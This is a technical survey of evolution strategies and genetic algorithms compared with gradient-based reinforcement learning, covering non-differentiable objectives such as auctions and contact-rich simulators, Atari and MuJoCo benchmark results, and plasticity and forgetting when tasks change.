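Suppose network A scores 200, but adding noise of size σ to its weights makes half of its copies fail and score 0. Network B scores 150, and so do its noisy copies. A itself has the higher expected return, but B is better under the ES objective because A's noisy copies average only 100.

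A GA that makes 500 children of each network and keeps the top 20 will choose children of A every time, since about 250 of them score 200. The children that fail have no effect on selection, although the GA spends compute evaluating such failures in every generation. The average child's performance doesn't affect selection as long as enough children do very well.

Squaring every positive score would not change which parents the GA selects, but it would change the updates of a policy gradient or plain ES. To reduce noise, many versions of ES also use only the ranking of the returns, so they don't follow the exact slope of the average return.

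### A first-price auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays their bid. If the item is worth v to a bidder who bids b, their profit is v − b if they win and 0 if they lose.

Raising a winning bid by 0.01 costs the bidder 0.01, so the derivative of the profit is −1. A losing bid raised very slightly almost always still loses, so the derivative is 0. The profit jumps where the bid overtakes the rival's, but the derivative on either side does not reflect the jump. Each auction's gradient therefore lowers the bid or leaves it unchanged. In *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* (Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues), backpropagation from observed profits leads all bidders to bid zero.

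The expected profit has a different slope. Suppose there is one rival, who values the item at a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and bids half of it. Li and Wellman give this as the known equilibrium for two bidders; with N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of the value. The rival's bid is then uniform on [0, 0.5], and a bid of b up to 0.5 wins with probability 2b. The expected profit is

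2b(v − b)

and its slope is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. A bid above 0.5 always wins, so going higher only costs more. The best reply to a rival who bids half is therefore also to bid half, which is what makes it an equilibrium.

With v = 0.8, a bid of 0.3 wins 60% of the time, and the expected profit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Bidding 0.4 would raise it to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The true slope at 0.3 is +0.4, so the bidder should bid more. The average of the individual derivatives is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, which has the wrong sign.

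The missing part is the chance that a higher bid turns a loss into a win. Raising the bid slightly increases the probability of winning at a rate of 2 per unit of bid, and each new win is worth v − b, or 0.5. This adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the −0.6, giving the correct +0.4. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, explain that the failure occurs because, when the payoff jumps, averaging its derivative gives a different answer from differentiating its average.

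Random changes to the bid recover the missing part. If the bid itself is the only weight, we can test a mirrored pair of bids, 0.35 and 0.25, against the same rival.

| Rival's bid | Probability | Profit from bidding 0.35 | Profit from bidding 0.25 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.35 | 20% | 0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Above 0.35 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

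The average difference is 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.04. Dividing it by the distance between the bids, 0.10, gives a slope of 0.4. The bids are far enough apart that some rival bids fall between them, and those auctions provide the information missing from the derivative.

Random noise in the bids doesn't change the best average bid here either, which is still v/2. If the bids have mean m and standard deviation s, and stay between 0 and 0.5, the expected profit is 2m(v − m) − 2s², so the noise lowers it by 2s² whatever the value of m.

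Bichler and colleagues use ES on a small neural network that turns a value into a bid. In each round they make 64 noisy copies of the network and average each copy's profit over about 131,000 simulated auctions. Because the rivals' values vary continuously, the chance of winning changes smoothly with the bid, so the average profit has a proper slope even though the profit from a single auction does not. A GA could use the same averages without estimating a slope. It would rank a bid of 0.4 above one of 0.3 if it averaged over enough auctions to detect a profit difference of 0.02.

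Kohring and colleagues instead change the auction so that backpropagation works. They divide the item among the bidders, and a bidder who offers b gets a share equal to exp(b/λ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all bidders. With λ = 0.01, a bidder who offers 0.30 against 0.31 gets about 27% of the item and pays the same share of the price. A slightly higher bid now earns a slightly larger share, so after a narrow loss the gradient points towards a higher bid.

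As λ shrinks, the smoothed auction approaches the real one, and the error in expected profit shrinks at least in proportion to λ. But a very small λ makes the slope near a tie so steep that the estimate becomes noisy again. The best results came from values just below 0.01, and the learned bids were closer to the known equilibrium than those from ES. Here, too, a gradient method learned from a discontinuous score, this time by replacing it with a smooth approximation.

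### When the simulator's own gradients mislead

Some simulators can calculate the derivative of the outcome with respect to every action. Backpropagating through such a simulator can beat methods that use only scores, but Suh and colleagues found that this depends on the physics, because robots and balls collide with things.

In one of their tasks, the goal is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. Some throws hit the wall, and over part of the range of throws, a small change makes no difference to the distance. The simulator's derivative there is exactly zero, so the search stalls. The score-based estimator, which uses the results of noisy throws, found the best throw because some of its throws were outside this flat region. In a tennis task, a paddle controlled by 21 weights had to bounce balls towards a target. Training on the simulator's gradients produced a policy that missed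 many of the balls, while the score-based estimator found one that worked.

Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps. This makes the simulator's gradient correct on average, but an estimate from a limited number of samples can still be wrong. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 over a range of only 0.001, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is centered on the ramp, about one sample in 2,500 lands on it and has a slope of 1,000, while the rest have a slope of 0. A batch of 100 samples misses the ramp about 96% of the time and gives an estimated slope of 0, with no spread between samples to reveal the error. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

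Stiff contacts cause problems for simulator gradients even when every sample makes contact. Suh and colleagues tested a task where one block pushes another, modelling the contact as a spring. Simulator gradients did better than the score-based estimator with a soft spring (stiffness 10) but worse with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000), because very steep slopes make the simulator's gradient vary widely from sample to sample.

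Long runs can cause the same problem through chaos, where tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Backpropagating through a run multiplies the derivatives of all its steps. If each step enlarges a small disturbance by 10%, 200 steps enlarge it about 190 million times. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) measured this in the four-legged Ant task. The average loss changed smoothly with the weights, but the variance of the simulator's gradient grew exponentially with the length of the run. The number of samples needed to average out that variance also grows exponentially, so averaging becomes impractical for long runs.

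They also give a simple picture of the cause, a broad bowl with small ripples on it:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The ripples are never more than 0.1 high, but their slope grows with their frequency w. At w = 100 it reaches about 3.2, while the slope of the bowl at x = 10 is only 0.2, so a derivative taken at a single point mostly measures the ripples. An estimate based on the scores of noisy points depends instead on the height of the ripples, which doesn't change with w. In the plots of Metz and colleagues, the variance of the derivative-based estimate keeps growing with w, while that of the score-based estimate stays constant.

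In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable simulators, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report similar effects in a chain of masses joined by springs. They launched the chain many times at speeds that differed by about a millionth. When it bounced back and forth between two walls, the spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. The spread didn't grow when the chain hit a single wall and flew off. Calculating the run with fewer decimal places, which increases rounding errors, changed the loss after 80 steps by at most about two parts in 10,000 but turned the gradient by nearly 40 degrees.

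Training can sometimes succeed with a poor gradient. Shu and colleagues also fitted the stiffness of the springs with an approximate gradient that pointed about 60 degrees away from the exact one. The two gradients did about equally well when the target came from the same rough solver. When it came from a more accurate solver, the error with the exact gradient was over 100 times smaller.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments of Suh and colleagues and confirmed the failures near jumps. They also tested three standard control tasks, two of them with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. In CartPole, the simulator's gradients did well and the score-based estimator lagged. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score-based estimator did better. In Ant, neither did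 well alone.

Mixing the score-based and simulator gradients gave the best results in Ant and Hopper. At each time step, the method gives the less noisy estimate more weight, so if the score-based estimate has four times the variance of the simulator's, the simulator's gradient gets 80% of the weight. Onoda and colleagues conclude that noise was a bigger problem than bias on these tasks. So the scores of noisy runs are worth using even with a differentiable simulator, and policy gradients can use them just as a GA can.

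### What the missing derivative decides

A score without a derivative rules out only backpropagation through the score itself. Policy gradient methods can still learn from the score if the policy is differentiable and its actions are random, and ES needs only scores, so the missing derivative is not a reason to choose a GA over either method.

A score that is the same for every candidate is a much harder obstacle. In the step-shaped example, suppose the weight starts at −5 instead of 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The average score still has a slope in theory, but only about three copies in 10 million would score 1. In a batch of 1,000, every copy would almost certainly score 0, and ES would estimate a slope of zero. A GA would have no basis for selection, because all 1,000 networks would be tied, as in MountainCar. All three methods need noise large enough for some runs to score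 differently.

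## How did evolved policies score against gradient-trained ones on games and robots?

In 2017, evolved networks scored about as well on Atari games as the standard gradient-trained ones, and trained in hours instead of days. Gradient-trained agents have since scored far higher on the same games. On simulated robots, evolution strategies (ES) did well, but the genetic algorithm (GA) took far longer than ES to train a humanoid to walk.

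### Evolution strategies on 51 games

Salimans and colleagues used ES to train a network on each of 51 Atari games, with 1 billion frames (screen images) per game. They compared its scores with published scores for A3C, a policy gradient method in which many copies of the agent play at the same time. A3C had trained for one day on 320 million frames. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. On most games, ES could match A3C's final score with three to ten times as much data. The two methods needed about the same amount of computation. ES does about a third as much work per frame because it does no backpropagation and doesn't estimate values.

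The count of 23 to 28 doesn't show that there were large gaps in both directions. In Kangaroo, ES scored 11,200 and A3C scored 106. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, ES scored 9.5 and A3C scored 552.

The main advantage of ES was speed. Like the later Deep GA, it took about an hour per game on 720 processor cores. Salimans and colleagues also used the same settings for every game, whereas gradient methods are often sensitive to their settings.

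ES needed one change to the network because, in some games, adding noise to the weights tended to produce policies that took the same action whatever was on the screen. The noisy copies therefore all scored about the same. Salimans and colleagues rescaled the signals inside the network using averages from a fixed batch of observations, which made the policy react to small differences in the image.

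### The Deep GA on 13 games

Such and colleagues modelled their Atari experiments on these and gave the GA the same 1 billion frames per game. They had the resources to test only 13 games, with five runs on each. From each run they took the elite that scored highest in any generation, had it play 200 new episodes and averaged the scores. The result for each game is the median of the five averages.

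"Deep Neuroevolution" (Such et al., 2017) compared the GA with published scores for DQN, A3C and ES, and with its own runs of random search. Random search draws networks from the same distribution as the GA's first generation and keeps the best one. It doesn't use mutation or selection over generations, so it measures how much of the GA's score comes from trying many networks.

DQN, ES and the GA each had the best score on three games, and A3C had the best score on four. The table shows six of the 13 games. Higher scores are better, and Skiing scores are negative because they measure time and penalties.

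| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

The GA had the best score of the four methods in three of the 13 games, Frostbite, Skiing and Venture. DQN scored at least six times as much as the GA in Assault, Enduro and Seaquest. Compared with each of the other three methods separately, the GA won six games, though it beat DQN in Gravitar by only 476 to 473.

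The GA's scores were still rising after 1 billion frames, so Such and colleagues ran it for 6 billion. Its score improved on every game, and it then beat ES on eight games, and DQN and A3C on seven each. The other methods got no extra frames.

Random search also did surprisingly well, beating DQN on three games, A3C on six and ES on three. The three games where it beat DQN were Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, the same three that the GA won. In Skiing and Venture, the median GA run passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection or mutation. That generation consisted of about 1,000 random networks, and the best of them played better than a network that DQN had trained for more than a week.

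In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo, then goes inside for a large reward. One random policy crossed four rows and back three times in 17 actions, built the igloo and entered it, then did the same on a harder level. It scored 3,620 in that game and had a median of 3,170 over 200 games with different starts, so its score did not come from luck or from memorising a sequence of moves alone. Such and colleagues concluded that some of these games are easy and that the leading algorithms did badly on them for reasons other than difficulty.

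HyperNEAT, a relative of NEAT that evolves a compact rule for generating the weights, also scored well above DQN and A3C in Frostbite and Skiing. The comparison table of Salimans and colleagues lists its 2014 scores as 2,260 in Frostbite and about −7,984 in Skiing.

The GA beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Selection and mutation therefore helped, but how much depended on the game. The GA scored almost four times as much as random search in Frostbite but only 10% more in Assault.

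### What the frames, games and baselines do to the comparison

The GA trained on five times as many frames as DQN. Atari games run at about 60 frames per second, so 1 billion frames is about 193 days of continuous play, against 39 days for DQN's 200 million. (An agent chooses an action only every fourth frame, so the GA's networks made about 250 million decisions.)

DQN used much more computation, however, because it reuses stored experience many times and each update needs a backward pass through the network. Such and colleagues estimate that DQN's 200 million frames took five times as much network computation as the GA's 1 billion, and that DQN ran for 7 to 10 days, compared with about four hours for the GA on a desktop. The GA is therefore better when frames are quick to collect, as they are from an emulator, and DQN is better when they are slow to collect, as they are from a real robot.

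The scores for A3C come from a different test. Such and colleagues scored the GA, DQN and ES from random starts, in which the agent does nothing for up to the first 30 steps of the game. For A3C they had only scores from human starts, which are positions taken from games that people played. Agents don't train on those positions, so this test is probably harder, and the A3C scores may be too low. But this A3C had trained for four days on 1 billion frames, while the version in Salimans and colleagues' comparison had trained for one day. It scored 22,140 in Asterix, against 6,723 for the one-day version.

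Such and colleagues chose five of the games because ES did well on them, four because ES did badly, and the other four (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis) alphabetically. The alphabetical group is the closest to an unbiased sample, and the GA did not have the best score on any of them. It beat ES on two, DQN on one and A3C on none. Four games are too few to prove much, but these scores suggest that the even result over all 13 games depended partly on which games were chosen.

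The baselines were also weak. Such and colleagues used the original DQN rather than the improved version, Rainbow, which was already available, because their GA was just as basic. On the games the GA won, the original DQN had hardly learned to play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that after 200 million frames under a stricter protocol, DQN scored 280 in Frostbite and 3 in Venture. Random play scores 65 and 0 in those games.

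### Later agents on the same games

Researchers have since built gradient-trained agents that explore much better. *Agent57* (2020) introduced an agent of the same name, which passed the average human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set but needed up to 90 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, which reaches similar results with far fewer frames. The table compares both agents with the GA.

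| Game | Average human | GA, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 1 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 4,536 | 980 | 136,692 | 526,240 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −6,502 | −25,261 | −3,402 | −3,273 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 969 | 478 | 2,261 | 2,860 |
| Assault | 742 | 714 | 1,183 | 33,267 | 46,636 |
| Enduro | 861 | 60 | 437 | 2,339 | 2,361 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 798 | 2,147 | 577,162 | 960,181 |

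MEME beat the GA on all six games with a fifth of the GA's frames. It also beat the GA's scores after 6 billion frames, which were 6,220 in Frostbite, −5,541 in Skiing and 1,422 in Venture. The GA's best results were about as good as an average human player's, so much higher scores were possible.

Agent57, however, was still behind the GA in Frostbite, Skiing and Venture after 1 billion frames. Other strong agents never learned some of these games. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), PPO and two agents that learn a model of the game, MuZero and Dreamer, all scored about −30,000 in Skiing after 200 million frames, much worse than random play at −17,098. MuZero scored 0.4 in Venture, according to *Agent57*.

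Skiing may be hard for these agents because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, up to thousands of frames later. The delay doesn't affect the GA, which uses only the total reward.

The GA's speed advantage has also shrunk. In 2017, DQN took about 40 to 60 times as long as the GA on a desktop. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, trained a Q-learning agent with a memory of past frames on 200 million frames in less than a day, using a desktop computer with one graphics processor. That agent is far stronger than DQN and takes at most about six times as long as the GA.

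### Walking robots

Salimans and colleagues also tested ES on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They measured how many time steps ES needed to reach the score that TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, reached in 5 million steps. On easier tasks ES often needed fewer steps, such as 0.3 times as many for Swimmer and 0.6 times as many for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure. On Hopper and Walker2d it needed seven to eight times as many.

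The hardest task was a three-dimensional humanoid. ES took 11 hours to solve it on one machine with 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, which is 66 times faster with 80 times as many cores. Different runs of ES learned different ways of moving, including walking sideways and backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO.

Such and colleagues ran the GA on the same humanoid. The network received 376 numbers about the body's position and motion, set the force at 17 joints, and had about 167,000 weights. The median run took about 1,500 generations to pass 6,000, the score that earlier work had counted as solved, whereas ES took about 100. At 62,500 episodes per generation, the GA used about 94 million episodes to get there. It also ended with a slightly lower score than ES. Such and colleagues couldn't explain why a method that found good Atari policies so quickly was so slow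 here. Network size isn't the reason, because ES solved the task with a similar network.

A few months later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, solved the same tasks with linear policies instead of neural networks. Like the smallest cart-pole policy, these policies compute each output, here a joint force, as a weighted sum of the inputs. The humanoid policy has 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights. Despite the title, the method is a plain form of ES with mirrored pairs, not the random search that Such and colleagues ran.

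Mania and colleagues made three additions. Their method divides each step by the spread of the scores, so the steps don't become a thousand times larger as the rewards grow. It rescales each input to a similar range, which has much the same purpose as scaling mutations by sensitivity. It also ignores directions in which neither member of a pair scored well.

The linear humanoid policies reached an average reward above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. Training took about 142,600 episodes to pass 6,000, roughly 650 times fewer than the GA used. The two policies have very different numbers of weights, so the ratio doesn't reflect only the difference in search methods. On a 48-core machine, half of 100 training runs passed 6,000 within 21 minutes, and Mania and colleagues estimate that their method needed at least 15 times less computation than ES.

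Linear policies lost to gradient methods on some tasks. After 1 million steps on Walker2d, PPO scored about 3,500 and the linear policy 894. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic (SAC), a gradient method that reuses stored experience, scored about 11,500 and the linear policy 5,024. Across 100 random seeds, training a linear policy succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d, so the comparisons of three to six runs that were usual at the time can easily mislead.

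The reward can also be misleading. The humanoid earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training because their search kept finding policies that stood still. Earlier papers had set thresholds for success at 2,500 or 5,280, and a humanoid that barely moves can exceed the first and nearly reach the second.

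In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht argued that these benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning sensible ways to walk. If so, a good score is weak evidence of how well either a gradient-based or an evolutionary method would work on a real robot.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still involve unequal amounts of data. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) compares NEAT and an extension of it with PPO and SAC on four control tasks. A full evolutionary run has up to 300 networks per generation and 500 generations. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is up to 150 million steps, compared with 10 million for PPO and SAC. The paper therefore also reports results for evolved networks limited to 10 million steps, which allows a population of 100 only 100 generations.

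Martínez and colleagues compared ES with DQN and PPO on tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units. ES quickly found a stable policy using only 16 noisy copies per round. DQN eventually scored higher but needed many more steps, and its score sometimes collapsed during training and didn't recover.

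In Breakout, DQN reached about 30 points from pixels, while ES stalled at about 1.5. Martínez and colleagues also trained ES on the 128 numbers in the game's internal memory instead of the image, using a network about a tenth of the size. It learned faster at first but stalled at about 4. ES can do better than 1.5, since this experiment used only 50 copies per round and Salimans and colleagues used thousands. But even in their experiments, ES reached only 9.5 after 1 billion frames.

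On HalfCheetah, PPO was 20 times faster than ES. On Hopper and Walker2d, PPO never converged, and its scores fluctuated at a low level. ES improved slowly and steadily on both, although it did not fully solve Walker2d. Martínez and colleagues conclude that ES is slower but more reliable.

Their evidence for that is weak. The robot experiments used one fixed random seed, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. The listed settings for PPO also include a large store of past experience, which PPO doesn't normally use, so the setup may have been faulty. In the comparison by Mania and colleagues, PPO reached about 2,300 on Hopper and 3,500 on Walker2d within 1 million steps.

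Martínez and colleagues also tested whether ES could give a gradient method a head start. Such and colleagues had suggested something similar for GAs, that evolution might work better early in training and gradients later. In Flappy Bird, DQN learned much faster when it started from a network that ES had trained. In Breakout and the robot tasks, it made little or no difference. One likely reason is that PPO trains two networks, one that acts and one that estimates returns, and ES had trained only the first.

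Training with PPO first and evolution strategies (ES) second has worked better than the reverse. Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025), in *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, trained a simulated robot arm with PPO and then switched to ES for the last 17% to 33% of the steps. They tested three tasks with nine random seeds each and gave every method the same total number of steps. The average success rate, leaving out the best and worst quarters of runs, was 67.2% for PPO alone and 85.0% with ES at the end. On the drawer-opening task, the average rose from 67.0% to 97.8%.

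Ordinary ES, which uses normally distributed noise, raised the success rate only to 73.7%, a gain well within the margin of error. The larger gain came from noise that capped each weight change, which kept the search close to the policy PPO had found. Hirschowitz and Ramos had tuned the settings for the capped noise, which may have put ordinary ES at a disadvantage. They argue that policy gradients become small and noisy once a policy is fairly good, and that small random changes to the weights can still improve it.

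An evolved policy also did at least as well as a PPO-trained one at Sparrow Mahjong, a simplified version of the tile game with hidden information and a lot of luck. *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Agents for Sparrow Mahjong* (2025) compares two networks with the same design, trained on the same number of games and tested over 1 million games. Evolution took about 40 minutes on average, against 107 for PPO. Nisioti and colleagues compared a GA, ES and PPO on tasks that change during training, where the ability to adapt matters as well as the score.

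### Which tasks suited evolved policies

Evolved policies did best where random networks differed in score and a few of them were good, so random search is a useful first test of whether evolution will work. In Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, random search beat DQN, and the genetic algorithm (GA) scored higher still. In Assault, Enduro and Seaquest, random search found almost no good policies, and the GA's score stayed low even after 6 billion frames.

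Evolution also seems to do better when rewards come late. The clearest case is Skiing, which strong gradient-trained agents were still failing at years later. MuZero also scored almost nothing in Venture. The GA may also explore better there because a mutated network behaves consistently for a whole episode, while an agent that explores by taking random actions rarely completes the long sequence of moves that leads to a reward.

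Evolution did badly in games where the agent must constantly react accurately to moving objects and each action quickly affects the score. In Breakout, the best example, ES scored 9.5 with 1 billion frames and about 1.5 in the much smaller test. Learning from every step, as Q-learning does, is a large advantage in such games.

For robots, the number of inputs and weights seems to matter less than how the method uses its scores. ES and linear random search both learned to control the humanoid by averaging over many noisy copies, while the GA, which keeps only the best copies, took far longer. Averaging may suit walking because many small improvements to balance and speed add up.

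Averaging does not help when the reward is misleading. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues put a three-sided enclosure in front of the humanoid and rewarded it for the distance it walked forwards. ES had solved the task without the enclosure, but with it the humanoid walked in and got stuck in every run. The GA failed similarly in a maze with dead ends close to the goal.

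## Do evolved policies cope better when the task changes?

Most of the comparisons so far trained each policy on one fixed task. Outside a benchmark, the task often changes, for example when a robot's joints wear out or rival bidders in an auction change their strategies. Training then has to continue, and the policy may learn the new task badly, or learn it but get worse at the old one, which is called forgetting. Researchers call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability.

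Policy gradient methods have trouble with both. After a series of tasks, a network often learns the next one less well than a newly initialized network would. This is called loss of plasticity, and Nisioti and colleagues list several suspected causes. One is dormant units, which output zero for every input. Their slope is also zero, so backpropagation cannot change their weights. Another is that the weights drift far from their starting values, where a network learns most easily. A third is that an update computed for some situations also changes the policy's actions in others. These symptoms tend to appear together, and researchers disagree about which of them cause the loss.

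Mutation doesn't need a gradient, so it can revive a silent unit. Nisioti and colleagues tested whether evolution also copes better with change overall by comparing evolution strategies (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA) with PPO and four modified versions of PPO.

### Eighteen settings and two scores

The 18 settings use six environments, among them CartPole, MountainCar, HalfCheetah and Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that the policy sees as pixels. The policies have between 371 and 1.1 million weights. Some settings add a fixed offset to every observation, as a badly calibrated sensor would. Others change the physics, for example by tripling the pole's length. Still others reverse the actions, so that the output that pushed left now pushes right. In MiniGrid, a navigation task, the size of the room changes, and in Kinetix each new task is a new puzzle.

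Each run consists of 20 tasks, either a sequence of different tasks or two tasks that alternate ten times. No method receives a signal when the task changes, and every method gets the same number of time steps.

Three of the four modified versions of PPO aim to preserve plasticity. ReDo resets dormant units, TRAC pulls the weights back towards their starting values, and C-CHAIN penalises updates that change the policy's actions in other situations. The fourth, population-based PPO, trains several PPO networks, usually eight, and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Including it shows how much a population helps when the networks still learn by gradient descent.

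Let Rᵢ,ⱼ be the return on task i after training on task j. The learning score is the average return on each task straight after training on it, and the forgetting score is the average return lost by the end of the run:

LA = (1/T) Σᵢ Rᵢ,ᵢ

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ (Rᵢ,ᵢ − Rᵢ,T)

T is the number of tasks, and the second sum leaves out the last task. When two tasks alternate, forgetting is instead the return lost on one task by the end of training on the other.

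Suppose a policy earns 480 on one cart-pole task, then 450 on a second, but then only 300 on the first. Its learning score is 465, the average of the first two returns, and its forgetting score is 180, the drop on the first task. Nisioti and colleagues rescale returns so that 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best learning score of any method in that setting. If the untrained network earns 15 and the best learning score is 465, this policy scores 1 for learning and 0.4 for forgetting. The difference, 0.6, measures the trade-off between the two and is close to the share of the best return that the policy still earns on old tasks.

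### What each method learned and lost

The GA learned new tasks best in 10 of the 18 settings, but it forgot more than ES in all 18. ES had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting in 8 settings, and in those it beat every gradient method by a statistically significant margin. No gradient method significantly beat both evolutionary methods in any setting.

The GA's advantage was clearest when the actions reversed in MountainCar and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Only the GA fully learned both action orderings, although it had to relearn them after every switch. ES learned one ordering and then stopped improving. After the switch, nearly all of its noisy copies earned the same return, so it could not tell which changes would improve the policy. The GA's networks differed much more from one another, so it was more likely that one of them already did something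 useful.

On HalfCheetah, the gradient methods learned better than ES and the GA, with or without task changes. Running fast takes finely tuned weights, which gradient steps can reach more easily. However, the gradient methods also lost more of what they had learned. When the task alternated between two sensor offsets, population-based PPO kept 0.20 of the best score on the old task, while ES kept 0.39.

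The three versions of PPO designed to preserve plasticity often learned new tasks better than PPO. C-CHAIN did so in 15 settings, ReDo in 10 and TRAC in 8. But each also forgot more than PPO in more than half of the settings.

Ordinary PPO's poor plasticity in the main comparison may be partly a result of overtraining. In CartPole, each task lasted 154 million time steps, many more than PPO needs to learn to balance a pole. On Acrobot, Nisioti and colleagues found that making only an eighth as many updates raised PPO's learning score over a sequence of tasks from 0.44 to 1.00. A learning rate ten times smaller worked almost as well. Fewer updates also explain why population-based PPO had the best trade-off among the gradient methods, since its eight networks share the budget and each makes an eighth of the updates.

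PPO still forgot earlier tasks when it made fewer updates. When a CartPole task alternated with a version that had a longer pole, PPO with an eighth of the updates kept 0.67 of the best score on the old task, while ES kept 1.00.

Nisioti and colleagues also varied the search settings. On the three classic control tasks, the GA learned at every mutation scale they tried, from a tenth to ten times the usual value. ES learned reliably only at its usual noise level and at three times that level. Shortening or lengthening the tasks did not change the overall results.

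The usual symptoms of plasticity loss either did not appear in the evolved networks or did no harm. In CartPole with reversed actions, the share of PPO's hidden units that were dormant rose from 14% after the first task to 50% after the twentieth. For ES and the GA, it averaged 24% and did not build up over the run. The GA's weights grew 10 to 100 times larger in the classic control tasks, but it kept learning. In these networks, multiplying a whole layer's weights by the same positive number barely affects which action scores highest, so selection does not limit the growth.

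### How wide is the neighbourhood of a solution?

To explain why ES forgets less, Nisioti and colleagues measured how far they could randomly change a trained network's weights before it failed. They counted a task as solved if the network's rescaled return was at least 0.5, halfway between an untrained network's score and the best learning score. The neighbourhood width is the size of random change at which half of the changed copies no longer solve the task.

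The measurement starts from the network at the end of a task and changes each layer's weights in a random direction. The length of the change is a fraction ε of the length of the layer's list of weights (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). In the worked example of the Deep GA, the first child had weights 0.14, 0.43, 0.49 and 0.98, which give a length of about 1.19. With ε = 0.1, the change would have a length of about 0.12, spread randomly over the four weights. The noise is scaled because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the network's behaviour unchanged. With noise of a fixed size, the two versions would seem to have different widths.

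Nisioti and colleagues tested 64 randomly changed copies of a network at each of eight sizes of change (ε), from 0.001 to 3, and interpolated between the sizes on a logarithmic scale. If 20% of the copies fail at ε = 0.1 and 80% fail at ε = 0.3, the width, where half would fail, is about 0.17. They left out networks that had not solved their own task, because small changes to a failed network also fail or make no difference, so its width would be meaningless.

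The table shows the widths as multiples of PPO's.

| Environment | ES | GA |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid | 5.6 | 2.3 |

ES had the widest neighbourhoods because it maximises the average return of noisy copies of the policy. On Kinetix, however, where the network had over a million weights, its neighbourhoods were only about as wide as PPO's.

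Width matters for forgetting if the neighbourhoods of two tasks overlap, because a network in the overlap can adapt to the new task and still solve the old one. Nisioti and colleagues tested 64 random changes to a network, at ε = 0.1, and measured the overlap as the share after which it solved both the task it had just learned and the next one. Across methods and settings, this share had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the trade-off score. Part of this correlation is expected, because a network that already solves both tasks tends to do well on both measures. It also can't show that the overlap causes the better trade-off.

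A small artificial example shows why a GA might leave an area that suits both tasks while ES stays there. The example alternates between two tasks that depend on only two weights, and in one flat area both tasks give the top score. ES reached this area and stayed. The GA found it too, but only 1 of 24 runs ended there. All the networks in the flat area score equally, so the population drifts until the next switch pulls it towards the peak of the current task. With a much smaller mutation scale, the GA stayed in 21 of 24 runs.

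### The best member or the average?

ES trains one central network, which is the clear one to test, but a GA ends with a whole population. Such and colleagues tested the population's best member, while Nisioti and colleagues tested a network whose weights are the average of the population's weights. Averaging lets one network represent each method and avoids the bias of picking the highest of many noisy scores, which is partly luck.

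The average of the population's networks can understate the GA's performance because, as with crossover, combining networks that solve a task in different ways can produce one that fails. Even without task changes, the average network on MountainCar failed to reach the flag in half of the runs, although the best member reached it. Nisioti and colleagues therefore modified the GA on MountainCar and Kinetix. Whenever more than a tenth of the population scored higher than the average network, the algorithm reduced the mutation scale and bred from fewer parents, which made the networks more similar. A quarter of the children still came from the whole population at the original mutation scale, so the search could respond to a new task.

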